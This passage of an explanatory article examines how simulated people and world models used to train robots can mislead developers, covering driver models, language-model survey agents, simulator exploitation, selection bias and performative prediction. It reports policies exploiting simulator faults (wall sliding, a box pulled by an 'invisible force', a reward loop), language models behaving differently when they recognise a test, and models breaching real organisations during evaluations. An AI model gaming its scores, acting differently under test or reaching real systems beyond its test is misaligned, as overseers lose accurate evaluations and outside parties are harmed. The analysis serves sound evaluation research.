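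That is good evidence of transfer to a new situation, and the tests also show why a realistic simulated driver must sometimes crash. When an oncoming car headed straight at them, most people in a driving simulator collided with it, and the simulated driver did so in 82 per cent of runs. When the researchers let the simulated driver consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in only 52 per cent. A benchmark that rewards avoiding collisions would favour this less realistic version.

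The researchers then removed parts of the model one at a time, and some of the altered drivers behaved like the fixed and flexible walkers in the corridor. Without the expectation that others obey the rules, the simulated driver reacted to a braking car much as before, but it avoided almost every collision at the intersection, unlike the real drivers. A developer with only braking records could not have told the altered model from the original. Removing the limit on noticing that a car's image is growing sped up reactions to distant braking cars but changed little elsewhere.

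The model is weaker on the spread test. Its reaction times varied less than people's, and it crashed slightly less often than people when the other car never stopped. About a tenth of the people in that version crashed without any visible reaction, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model doesn't represent distraction. The experiments also don't test interaction, since the other car followed a set path whatever the driver did. Waymo uses the model, under the name ReD, to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes, but the model's role in safety claims is a separate question from how well it matches people.

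To adapt the model to the corridor, a developer would have to replace the car with a nurse and add a realistic account of how people notice something crossing their view, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The researchers say the model lacks such an account. The developer would also need to know what the nurse expects of a robot. If she assumes that it will stop for her, she may react late, as the drivers did at the intersection.

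### People on foot and real robots

Checks on simulated pedestrians around robots are mostly less direct. The AI ratings of GROVE's crowds have the same weakness as the human ratings of *ReactDrive*. Treating the robot as another pedestrian, the default in *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation*, assumes the result of the novelty test instead of measuring it. A successful robot trial, such as NavIsaacLab's in a school corridor, does not validate the simulated walkers either, because the real people may have done most of the avoiding.

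The recordings that Trepella and colleagues made to compare eight robot controllers would allow a better test. A developer could fit simulated walkers to the trials with seven of the controllers, predict the trials with the eighth, and repeat this until each controller had been left out once. If the controllers differ in how readily they give way, the trials contain the variation needed to distinguish the fixed rule from the flexible one.

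The five repeats of each trial would also show how accurate the developer can expect the simulator to be. If the closest distance between person and robot varies by 15 centimetres between repeats, a typical error of 15 centimetres may come from that variation, but one of 60 centimetres would mean the simulator is flawed.

### Simulating what people say

Language models offer a different kind of simulated person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. To simulate each person, they put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They then gave the simulated and real people the same surveys, economic games and social experiments.

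On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the agents gave the same answer as their human counterparts 68.85 per cent of the time. Guessing would have scored 27 per cent. People also change their minds or answer carelessly, so the researchers repeated the survey two weeks later and found that participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25 per cent of the time. They calculated:

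normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person / person's agreement with themselves = 68.85/81.25 ≈ 0.85

The often-quoted 85 per cent is this ratio, not the share of answers the agents got right, which was about 69 per cent. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and politics had a normalised accuracy of 71 per cent, so the interview added 14 percentage points.

Dividing an agent's accuracy by people's own consistency is fair, because no simulator can be expected to predict a change of mind. But an agent can get a high ratio without any insight into individuals. Suppose 80 per cent of people answer yes to a question, and 80 per cent repeat their own answer two weeks later. An agent that said yes for everyone would match 80 per cent of the original answers, so its normalised accuracy would be 1, yet it would fail the spread test completely.

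In a later revision based on the model Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues tested for such distortions. When agents were given only demographic facts, their answers had 70 per cent of the standard deviation of real people's answers, the same loss of spread as in the reaction-time example. Combining the interviews with survey data raised this to 87 per cent. The agents' attitudes also correlated too strongly with their political ideology. The average correlation was 0.57 with demographic facts and 0.38 with the fuller data, compared with 0.26 for real people.

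The fuller data also made the agents' answers more individual. Agents with only demographic facts matched the person 61 per cent of the time, but 75 per cent of the time they gave the same answer as an agent that knew nothing about the person. With interviews and surveys, agents matched the person 73 per cent of the time and the uninformed agent 64 per cent of the time.

The economic games, in which participants chose how to share or invest money with real payments at stake, are closer to behaviour than a survey. The extra information didn't help the agents in these games. Their average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everyone would have given 0.28. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The agents tended to choose more like someone maximising their earnings than the participants did. The researchers suggest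 that interviews reveal people's values but not how people act on those values when money or reputation is involved.

Other researchers build "digital twins" of survey respondents from their earlier answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides data for over 2,000 people who answered more than 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 0.72 for these twins, or 0.88 after normalisation, which is close to Park and colleagues' result. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares each twin's answers to new questions with those of its human counterpart.

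### Can simulated people screen experiments?

Supporters mainly want to use these agents to choose which ideas are worth testing on real people. Someone with 20 drafts of a public health message needs to know roughly which will work best, not how each reader will respond. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) offers some support for this use, as its simulation got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics.

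Its advantage in predicting how answers are distributed was smaller. For new questions from surveys like those in its training data, about 4.5 in every 100 simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6 if the national figures were used for every group. On another set of new questions, two general-purpose language models did better than the specialised simulation.

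Park and colleagues also tried to predict the results of five published social experiments, on subjects such as how perceived intent affects blame. In the 2024 version, real participants reproduced four of the original findings, and the interview-based agents reproduced the same four. The agents ranked the five effects by size correctly except for one adjacent pair, which they swapped. The correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was 0.98, but it depended heavily on one experiment whose effect was more than ten times as large as any other. Without that experiment, the correlation is about 0.75. The revised version, with different effect sizes, reports a correlation of 0.92 for the agents based on both interviews and surveys.

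Those agents also exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. This does little harm to a ranking, but a researcher who used the simulated effects to plan a follow-up experiment would recruit too few people. The number of participants needed is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the standardised effect size, so an effect 4.9 times too large would lead the researcher to recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

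Critics also worry that the language model may have read about a classic experiment during training and be repeating its result, a problem called leakage. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) says that this can't be ruled out for the commercial models it tested. Its data, like the five experiments, came from completed studies, so they can't show whether the twins would predict the effect of a new intervention. A fairer test would be to register the agents' predictions before anyone runs the experiment.

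The same paper discusses when twins could replace some human participants. As with SureSim's simulated runs, the saving depends on how well the twins track individual differences, and it must be large enough to justify the cost of collecting their data. Twins used for screening don't need to track those differences as accurately as twins that replace measurements.

All of these results concern answers and choices on a screen. None of the agents had to decide where to step as a machine approached, but a corridor simulator has to decide this for every person several times a second. The evidence on physical encounters comes from the traffic recordings, the driving-simulator experiments and the wheeled-robot trials, and only the wheeled-robot trials involve people on foot meeting a robot. A hospital could reasonably use language-model agents to choose between drafts of the robot's spoken warnings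 before trying the best few on staff. But the developer would have to measure distances to find out whether a nurse who says she trusts the robot also walks closer to it.

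## How can the robot's own AI make its simulator misleading?

A simulator can agree well with real robots and real people and still mislead a developer who trains a policy in it. Validation covers only the behaviour that somebody chose to test, but training tries a huge number of actions. Model exploitation begins when training keeps actions that score well only because of the simulator's errors. The robot doesn't have to intend this, because the training procedure favours whatever raises the score in the simulator.

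### Sliding along the walls

A well-documented case comes from Habitat, a simulator in which researchers train robots to find their way around buildings. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019; journal version 2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested whether scores in Habitat predict how well a real robot navigates. They arranged cardboard boxes in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned each layout and loaded the scans into Habitat. Nine policies then steered a small wheeled robot from point to point, with 405 runs in the room and 405 in the scans.

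With eight of the nine policies, the simulated robot reached its goal almost every time. The real success rates varied widely, and their correlation with the simulated ones was only 0.18. The researchers traced much of the problem to collisions. When the simulated robot drove into a box or a wall, it slid along the surface, whereas the real robot's bumper sensors make it stop. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line, so a robot that slid around a corner was credited with a shorter path that cut through the wall.

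Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off and ran the same policies again:

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of path-weighted scores | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The path-weighted score multiplies success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. Both columns leave out random errors in the robot's movements, so the difference between them comes from sliding. The researchers picked the better setting from 22 combinations by comparing each with the real results of these same nine policies, so the correlations in the right-hand column are probably a little higher than they would be for new policies.

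Scores from a large set of scanned buildings suggest that some policies learned during training to rely on sliding. Three of the nine had trained with sliding on, and their average path-weighted score fell from 0.61 to 0.34 when the researchers switched it off. The average for the other six fell less, from 0.63 to 0.46, but they had also trained with noisier movements, which may explain part of the difference.

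Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" on a real robot, but their own results are milder. In the room with the boxes, the three policies averaged 0.61 on the real robot and the other six averaged 0.55. A furnished home might have exposed the reliance on sliding more clearly, but nobody tested the real robot in one. In this study, the exploit harmed the simulator's usefulness as a test more than it harmed the robots' performance.

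Newer simulators often predict real results better. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), for example, reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results and 752 real picking runs. But such a correlation can fall once developers train new policies to score well in the same simulator.

### A box that jumps into the hand

In Habitat, a programmer could find the faulty rule and switch it off, but a learned world model has no such rule. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to lift a box by its soft handle. The policy learned entirely inside a world model built from 16.5 hours of recordings of the real robot. It soon learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, which made the simulated box jump into its grasp. In another run, the hand stayed well away from the box and pulled it closer with what the researchers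 call an "invisible force".

The researchers ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what the box did, and retrained the world model on the recordings. After seven rounds and 4.4 hours of extra data, a policy trained in the retrained model lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. This is good evidence that retraining fixed the faults the earlier policies had found, but other faults may remain that a different policy could exploit.

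Like CureWM, the method depends on failures that are safe to run in the real world, so it is hard to use around patients. Staff volunteers and a speed limit would make a corridor trial safer, but people who expect the robot may react differently from visitors who don't.

Sometimes the fault is in the score, so a better simulator won't help. Amigo and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot to push a cube into a goal. Under one training method, the robot repeatedly approached the cube and backed away, collecting a small reward each time.

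### Choosing the best is enough

A developer can get a misleading result without training anything in the simulator, just by choosing the policy that scores best in it. Suppose 100 policies all truly succeed 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the simulator is right on average, but its error for each policy is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the policy with the best simulated score will appear to succeed about 85 per cent of the time. With 10 policies the figure would be about 75 per cent, and with 1,000 about 92 per cent.

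Running more simulations doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from the simulator's mistakes about each policy, not from chance differences between runs. Errors that affect every policy equally don't change which policy is chosen, so the effect is smaller when the policies are similar.

Policies usually differ in quality, which makes selection worthwhile but still misleading. Let the true success rates vary around 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points. For a policy with a simulated score s, the expected true rate is:

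60 + (s − 60) × 5²/(5² + 10²) = 60 + (s − 60)/5

The highest simulator score among 100 policies will now be about 88 per cent, but the true rate of the policy with that score will average about 66 per cent. This is better than a random choice, though 22 points lower than the developer expects and well below the 72 or 73 per cent that the policy with the highest true rate would achieve.

A planner makes this kind of choice every time it picks a path. If 20 candidate paths past a nurse would each actually leave a gap of 50 centimetres, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the path with the widest predicted gap will appear to leave about 69 centimetres.

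### Why the training simulator cannot certify the policy

If the developer runs the winning policy in the same simulator again, it will score about 85 per cent again, because the error that helped it win is still there. A second simulator can reveal the error only if it goes wrong in different ways. If the two simulators' errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of ρ, the second will overstate the success rate by about ρ × 25 points. On average, it will give the true 60 per cent if ρ is 0, but 75 per cent if ρ is 0.6. In the latter case, the developer may take the agreement between two high scores as confirmation.

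Separate data matter because models with the same gaps in their training tend to do poorly in the same situations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, trained six world models on expert demonstrations of robot-arm tasks. They then gave the models other actions, such as slightly altered demonstrations, the choices of learned policies, and movements drawn from everything the arm could do. A physics simulator supplied the correct outcome of each. All six models did worse on these actions than on demonstrated ones. The error in the simulated gripper's path, which combines position and rotation, rose by between 1.0 and 3.5 centimetres, and the share of visibly broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. The models shared a weakness on these actions, though this doesn't prove that they made identical mistakes. A policy in training is likely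 to try such actions as it departs from the demonstrations.

Models with a common origin can share errors even when their data are separate. For example, two world models that start from the same pretrained video generator can inherit the same false idea of how cups fall. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which one network both chooses the actions and predicts their results. If that network has learned too little about wheelchairs, it could choose a dangerous action and also fail to predict the danger, so the test would miss it. Similarly, an AI judge that picked the successful runs for training should not also score the final test.

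The developer should test the chosen policy in real trials even if two independent simulators agree, because real trials have none of the simulator's errors. Fifty runs would estimate a true success rate of 60 per cent with a standard error of about 7 points. However, selection can bias real trials too. If a developer tries ten equally good versions in 50 real runs each and reports the best result, a true rate of 60 per cent will look like about 71. To avoid this, the developer should choose the policy first and then run new trials with it. If the developer changes the policy in response to the results, those trials have become part of the training, and the final version needs new ones.

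### Do uncertainty estimates prevent exploitation?

Many researchers try to keep a planner away from predictions that are likely to be wrong. One common method is an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task with different random starting values or different samples of the data. Where the data are plentiful, the models should agree. Where they disagree, the planner subtracts a penalty:

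penalised score = average prediction − λ × spread of the predictions

Here λ sets how cautious the planner is. Suppose five models predict how much room the corridor robot will leave when it passes a drip stand. They predict 40, 41, 39, 40 and 40 centimetres for a familiar path, and 60, 35, 72, 20 and 58 for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar path has a higher average, 49 centimetres against 40, but its standard deviation is about 19. With λ at 1, its penalised score is about 30, compared with about 39 for the familiar path, so the planner chooses the familiar path.

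The penalty fails when all the models make the same error. If the glass doors were open in every recording, all five models may predict a clear path through a closed door, and because their predictions agree, no penalty applies. In the example of the 100 policies, the 10-point error might combine a part that all the models share, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a separate part for each model, with a standard deviation of 6. Averaging five models shrinks only the separate part, which lowers the total to about 8.4 points. The best policy will still appear to succeed about 81 per cent of the time, and an unlimited number of models would only lower that to 80 per cent.

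Uncertainty estimates from a single model can also be too low. Amigo and colleagues used a large world model to generate runs and a smaller one to work out how to improve the policy. They had each model make eight predictions for the same recorded actions, then divided how far the predictions differed from one another by how far they were from reality. The ratio was 0.67 for the large model and 0.28 for the small one, which they describe as "confidently wrong". When they trained policies with the small model alone, the real robots failed every attempt in all three tasks.

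Wang and colleagues point out that a model's uncertainty estimates may be accurate on average but too low for the plans that a planner selects. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 plans a 95 per cent interval for the room it leaves. Even if the intervals are correct overall, about 25 plans will leave less room than the bottom of their interval. Those plans look better than they are, so the planner will choose them more often than it would by chance. Wang and colleagues also cite work on COMBO, a method for learning from recorded data, whose developers found cases in which unreliable uncertainty estimates made the policy worse.

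Two other safeguards don't require the model to estimate its own errors. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, list short simulated runs among the standard remedies, because errors have less time to build up. A developer can also penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting version, which keeps it near behaviour in the model's training data. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes using both. But a three-second prediction can't show that the robot will be stuck between two beds after ten seconds. And a policy that stays close to human demonstrations will keep their weaknesses and remain exposed to any simulator faults near them. Amigo and colleagues let their policies learn from scratch without such a limit, and had to fix the exploits afterwards.

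None of these methods can account for a hazard that the developer left out of the score. If the robot loses no points for blocking a fire door, an accurate and cautious planner may still park it there.

### How an error travels round the loop

Wang and colleagues divide a system built around a world model into six stages: data and observations, state and memory, prediction, planning, action, and feedback. An error at one stage can pass through the others and come back in the next round of training.

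Suppose the hidden obstacle in their earlier example is a visitor in a wheelchair who passes behind a parked linen trolley. The laser scanner works correctly, but at the second stage the robot's memory deletes any object that has been out of view for two seconds. The world model therefore predicts a clear path, and the planner maintains the robot's speed. As the wheelchair comes out from behind the trolley, a separate safety circuit overrides the planner's command and brakes, and the robot stops 20 centimetres from the wheelchair.

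Nobody is hurt, but in the sixth stage a world model can learn the wrong thing from this near miss. Suppose the log stores only the planner's command, "keep speed", and the outcome, a safe stop. A world model trained on the log will predict that keeping speed past the trolley ends safely, which makes the next planner more likely to do it. The prediction is correct for the robot and its safety circuit together, but it becomes wrong if the developer changes the circuit or uses the model to find out whether the robot still needs one. Logging the executed command as well as the planned one avoids this error.

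The log also affects where the developer looks for the fault. The fault was in the robot's memory, which held an empty corridor, and the world model's prediction of a clear path was reasonable given that memory. A developer who sees only that the model predicted a clear path and a wheelchair appeared might blame the model and retrain it, which would leave the memory fault in place. Wang and colleagues therefore trace a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. To do that, a developer needs records of what the robot sensed, held in memory, predicted and did.

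Few researchers have measured the whole chain, even though the survey covers 163 works. The survey's evidence on mislabelled commands comes from training a policy in simulation, not from a robot in service. Researchers have measured how much world models forget earlier skills after an update, but mostly by how well the robot does its task. They have rarely tested whether a safe robot stays safe after an update.

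### What the robot's own data leave out

Several groups now alternate between improving the policy and improving the world model. *World-Gymnast* (2026) describes the basic cycle: run the current policy on the real robot, retrain the world model on the resulting data, then improve the policy inside the retrained model. The strongest reason to do this is that the model gets data about the behaviour it will have to predict.

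*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the cycle with a robot arm that stacked blocks, opened books, wiped a whiteboard, scooped snacks and drew circles. In each of two rounds, the researchers ran the real robot 50 times on each task and retrained Ctrl-World on those runs and its original data. The retrained model then generated 500 imagined runs per task. An AI judge picked out the successes, and the researchers trained the policy on those and the real successes.

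Training the model on the policy's own real runs greatly reduced its optimism bias. Guo and colleagues used two versions of the model to replay the actions from 50 short recordings of the robot handling an object. The version trained only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 real failures as successes, while the version also trained on the policy's runs showed 1. The second version missed slightly more of the 30 real successes, 4 instead of 2.

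Such errors matter more in this cycle than in an ordinary test, because the judge keeps only the apparent successes. The following estimate assumes that half of 500 imagined runs should succeed, that the error rates from the 50 recordings apply to all of them, and that the judge makes no mistakes. With the earlier model, about 371 runs would pass, and 37 per cent of those would teach the policy actions that fail in reality. With the retrained model, about 229 would pass, and about 5 per cent of those would be false successes.

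The arm's success rate on real tasks rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy, and the researchers attribute 11.6 of those points to the imagined runs. This gain doesn't validate the world model because, as Chen and colleagues point out, imagined runs may help a policy simply by showing it more varied images, even when the model wrongly predicts the effects of the policy's actions.

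*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) observes that the policy's experience and the model's predictions come to depend on each other. The policy determines which situations the robot enters, and the model learns only from those. If the model overestimates the robot's chance of overtaking a trolley safely, the robot will try it and the result will correct the error, though the robot may hit the trolley. If the model underestimates that chance, the policy will avoid overtaking, so no data will ever correct the error. The robot only loses time at first, but if a blocked corridor later leaves it no choice but to overtake, it will have to rely on untested predictions.

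Rare events can also be missing from the data because there are too few real runs, even when the robot does nothing to avoid them. Guo and colleagues collected only 500 real runs over two rounds.

An older remedy is to collect some of the data independently of the policy. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) draws half of each round's data from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration plan. If the corridor robot overtakes in 1 of every 1,000 deliveries under its own policy, 1,000 deliveries will give the developer about one example of overtaking. If 500 of those deliveries instead follow a plan in which the robot overtakes a fifth of the time, the developer will get about 100.

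In simulation, Chen and colleagues found that widening the training data with altered demonstrations, policy runs and other possible movements reduced a combined measure of path errors and broken videos by 19 to 48 per cent for five of the world models. But planned exploration covers only what its designer includes.

### Two points from software agents

Software agents can also mistake tests for reality, or reality for tests. Some language models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use. A robot policy could also behave differently in simulation without recognising that it is being tested. If simulated images look different from camera images, training can teach the policy to act carefully on one kind and carelessly on the other, and simulated tests alone would not reveal this.

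A test can also be less isolated than its designers intended. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. When a test environment lets a model's actions reach the outside world, they can do real damage whether or not the model treats its targets as real. A developer who connects a robot's software to a simulated hospital therefore has to check that the software can't send commands to real doors, lifts and robots.

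## What happens when people change their behaviour in response to the robot?

Once the robot starts work, people in the corridor may change how they treat it. The simulated people can then stop behaving like the real ones, even if the developer carefully validated them against records from before deployment. Economists found the same problem decades ago in their models of national economies.

In the 1970s, economists fitted models of the economy to past data and used them to advise governments on new policies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the models' success in forecasting the next few quarters was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. People decide how much to buy, invest or produce partly based on what they expect the government to do. When policy changes, their expectations change, and so do the relationships that economists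 measured under the old policy.

One of his examples concerns inflation. A seller who sees the price of her goods rise can't tell at once whether all prices are rising. Sellers therefore produce more when inflation is higher than they expected:

output above trend = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 per cent for years, so everyone expects 2 per cent. In the records, output is 1 per cent above trend in years when inflation reaches 4 per cent. A model fitted to those years would predict that permanent inflation of 6 per cent keeps output 2 per cent above trend. But once people expect 6 per cent, actual and expected inflation are equal, and output returns to trend.

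Forecasters in Lucas's day kept their models accurate by adjusting them whenever recent errors ran in one direction. Such adjustments help predict the next quarter, but not the effect of an untried policy. Lucas assumed that people respond optimally to what they expect, and some Keynesian economists doubted that his critique explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. But his warning about simulation requires only that people's behaviour depends on the policy. In the corridor, that policy is the robot's, including how fast it drives.

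### A prediction that deployment makes false

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and ℓ for its loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution that results when someone acts on the model's predictions. The model's average loss in use is its performative risk:

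PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the behaviour that they try to predict.

Suppose the corridor robot's model predicts only the share of people who will step aside. The robot's speed runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is its top speed. A faster robot gives people less time to move, so the invented rule for their behaviour is:

share who step aside = 0.9 − 0.5 × speed

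The robot drives faster when it expects more people to make way:

speed = k × predicted share

Before deployment, the developer watches people meet a robot that barely moves, and 90 per cent of them step aside. With k at 1, the deployed robot then moves at a speed of 0.9, and only 45 per cent step aside. Retrained on the new data, the model predicts a share of 0.45, so the robot slows to 0.45 and the share who step aside rises to 0.675. After the next retraining, the share is 0.5625. The predictions alternate between too high and too low, but each retraining halves their distance from 0.6, where they eventually settle.

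The original data were accurate, and collecting more would not have prevented the share from dropping to 45 per cent on the first day. The data validated a prediction about people around a nearly stationary robot, but the prediction stopped being true because the robot was no longer nearly stationary once it acted on it.

### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model, and a stable model may not be optimal. If the loss is the squared error for each person, the stable prediction of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.24, while a prediction of 0.575 has a slightly lower average loss of 0.23875. The lower prediction makes the robot slow down a little, so 61.25 per cent of people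 step aside. The prediction is now nearly 4 percentage points too low, but people's behaviour is further from an even split and so easier to predict, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds.

The two kinds of model lie close together if people react only weakly to the predictions. Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The first, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The second, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The third, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if:

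ε < γ/β

For squared error in the corridor, β and γ are both 2, and ε is k/2, because a change in the prediction changes the share by k/2 times as much. The condition is therefore k < 2. Above that value each correction overshoots by more than the last error, so the predictions don't settle unless something else stops them. A real robot has a top speed, which limits the swings:

| k | Predicted share after many rounds | Speed | People per 100 who don't step aside |
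|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 40 |
| 2.2 | alternates between 0.40 and 0.46 | 0.88, then 1 | 54, then 60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1 | 60 |

When k is 2.2, the robot alternates between two speeds for as long as the developer keeps retraining it. When k is 2.5 or higher, the robot always drives at top speed, and the predictions settle again.

The predictions in the first, second and fourth rows are exactly right, so all three robots would pass an accuracy test. Yet out of every 100 people, one robot creeps past the 25 who stay in its path, and another meets 60 at top speed. The accurate prediction of 0.6 doesn't show that the corridor is safe, because the loss penalises wrong predictions but not collisions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises a related, more general doubt. It describes predictors that shape the outcomes and still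 make predictions that no efficient test can tell from the truth, and asks whether such predictions are valuable.

The theory also assumes that people respond smoothly. If everyone stepped aside below half speed and nobody did at half speed or above, with k at 1 the prediction would flip between 1 and 0 after every retraining. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example and show that it has no stable model. They assume, too, that the same model produces the same behaviour whenever someone deploys it. Nurses who have met the robot every day for a year may behave differently than they did in the first week, so a prediction that had settled could start to drift even though nobody had changed the robot.

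### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

In the corridor example, a prediction that many people will step aside is self-defeating, because it makes the robot drive fast and fewer people then step aside. Perdomo and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling.

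The robot's predictions could also be self-fulfilling, because people don't always respond to speed as the invented rule assumes. According to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), pedestrians often take a car's slow approach as a sign that it will yield, especially when it is close to the crossing. Visitors might likewise walk in front of a slow robot and make way for a fast one. Suppose the share who step aside equals the robot's speed. With k at 1, a predicted share of 0.2 produces a slow robot and a real share of 0.2, and a predicted share of 0.9 produces a fast robot and a real share of 0.9. Every prediction comes true, so the developer can't use the data to choose between them.

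A developer is more likely to notice a self-defeating prediction, because its errors appear soon after deployment. A self-fulfilling prediction matches the new data, so the developer can detect it only by deliberately changing the robot's speed and checking whether people's behaviour changes too.

### Do people exploit cautious machines?

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) makes the best-known argument that people will change their behaviour, applying the game of chicken to road crossings. In the classic game, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian today usually gives way even when she has priority, because she would be hurt far worse in a collision and the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. A self-driving car that always avoids collisions removes that risk, so a pedestrian who knows the car will stop gains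 by walking.

In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he adds the condition that the car must be able to see the pedestrian and brake in time. A collision outside a school in January 2026 shows why this condition matters. The company said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 but still hit the child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Nothing suggests that the child was relying on the car to stop, but someone who did rely on it could be hit in the same way.

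Real robotaxis don't always yield to pedestrians. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how a *Washington Post* columnist tested a marked crossing near his home and recorded more than a dozen cars that drove on as he tried to cross. Pedestrians with that experience have less reason to assume they can walk out safely.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the game with a real vehicle. Each of 27 people walked across its path 20 times. Every half second, if the two were due to meet, the vehicle chose partly at random between full and half speed. It became more likely to slow down as the pedestrian got closer, but was never certain to yield. The pedestrians won 57 per cent of the conflicts. That figure is weak evidence of how people naturally behave, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point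 closer whenever the pedestrian won and further back whenever the vehicle won, to keep the contests evenly matched.

How the pedestrians yielded is more informative. They rarely yielded at 4 metres but almost always had by the time they reached the vehicle, which fits the model well. The fit implies that they considered a collision only as bad as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been protecting their personal space as well as avoiding contact. But the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and the pedestrians had to take tiny steps, so it was reasonable for them not to fear a collision much.

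The experiment also produced some unplanned adaptation. The operator in the vehicle had to make three emergency stops, and each time the pedestrian admitted to deliberately testing him. All of them said they would have been less aggressive without the operator there. The operator was there for safety, but his presence changed the behaviour under study. A minder beside the corridor robot may have the same effect.

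### What drivers do around robotaxis

There is more data on drivers than on pedestrians. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 of Waymo's recorded traffic scenes for drivers who changed lane just in front of another vehicle. They found 706 cases in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of cars with human drivers:

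| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The researchers suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car they know will give way, or may have learned, correctly, that it brakes reliably and that a shorter gap in front of it is safe enough. The scarcity of very short gaps fits the second explanation better. The merging cars were also typically about 7 kilometres per hour faster than the Waymo. The researchers treat this as a sign of exploitation, but a faster car in front is pulling away, which makes a short gap less dangerous.

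Alhuraish and colleagues warn that traffic simulators tuned only to human drivers underestimate how often and how severely people cut in front of automated cars. Their figures support only part of this, because such a simulator would show too few gaps under 10 metres but too many under 5. The study also compares how people cut in front of automated and human-driven cars, not how the same drivers behaved before and after robotaxis arrived. If Waymo's cars leave room where merging is easy, some of the difference would appear even without drivers adapting.

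Other evidence is just as hard to interpret. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one passenger's impression was that other cars "dare to cut in front of it" because the robotaxi won't compete for a lane. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites research that found drivers could exploit automated cars by merging abruptly, and other research that concluded drivers' reactions depend on how much they trust the technology, regardless of what the car does.

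Pedestrians also differ in how they react to automated vehicles. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a virtual-reality experiment in Leeds, where the 20 participants were less likely to cross if they thought a vehicle was automated. In an online survey of 589 people in China, those who trusted automated cars more were more willing to cross in front of them. If trust grows with experience, pedestrians who hesitate at first could become more willing to cross, and a simulator fitted in the first month would then underestimate how often people walk out.

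### The developer adapts too

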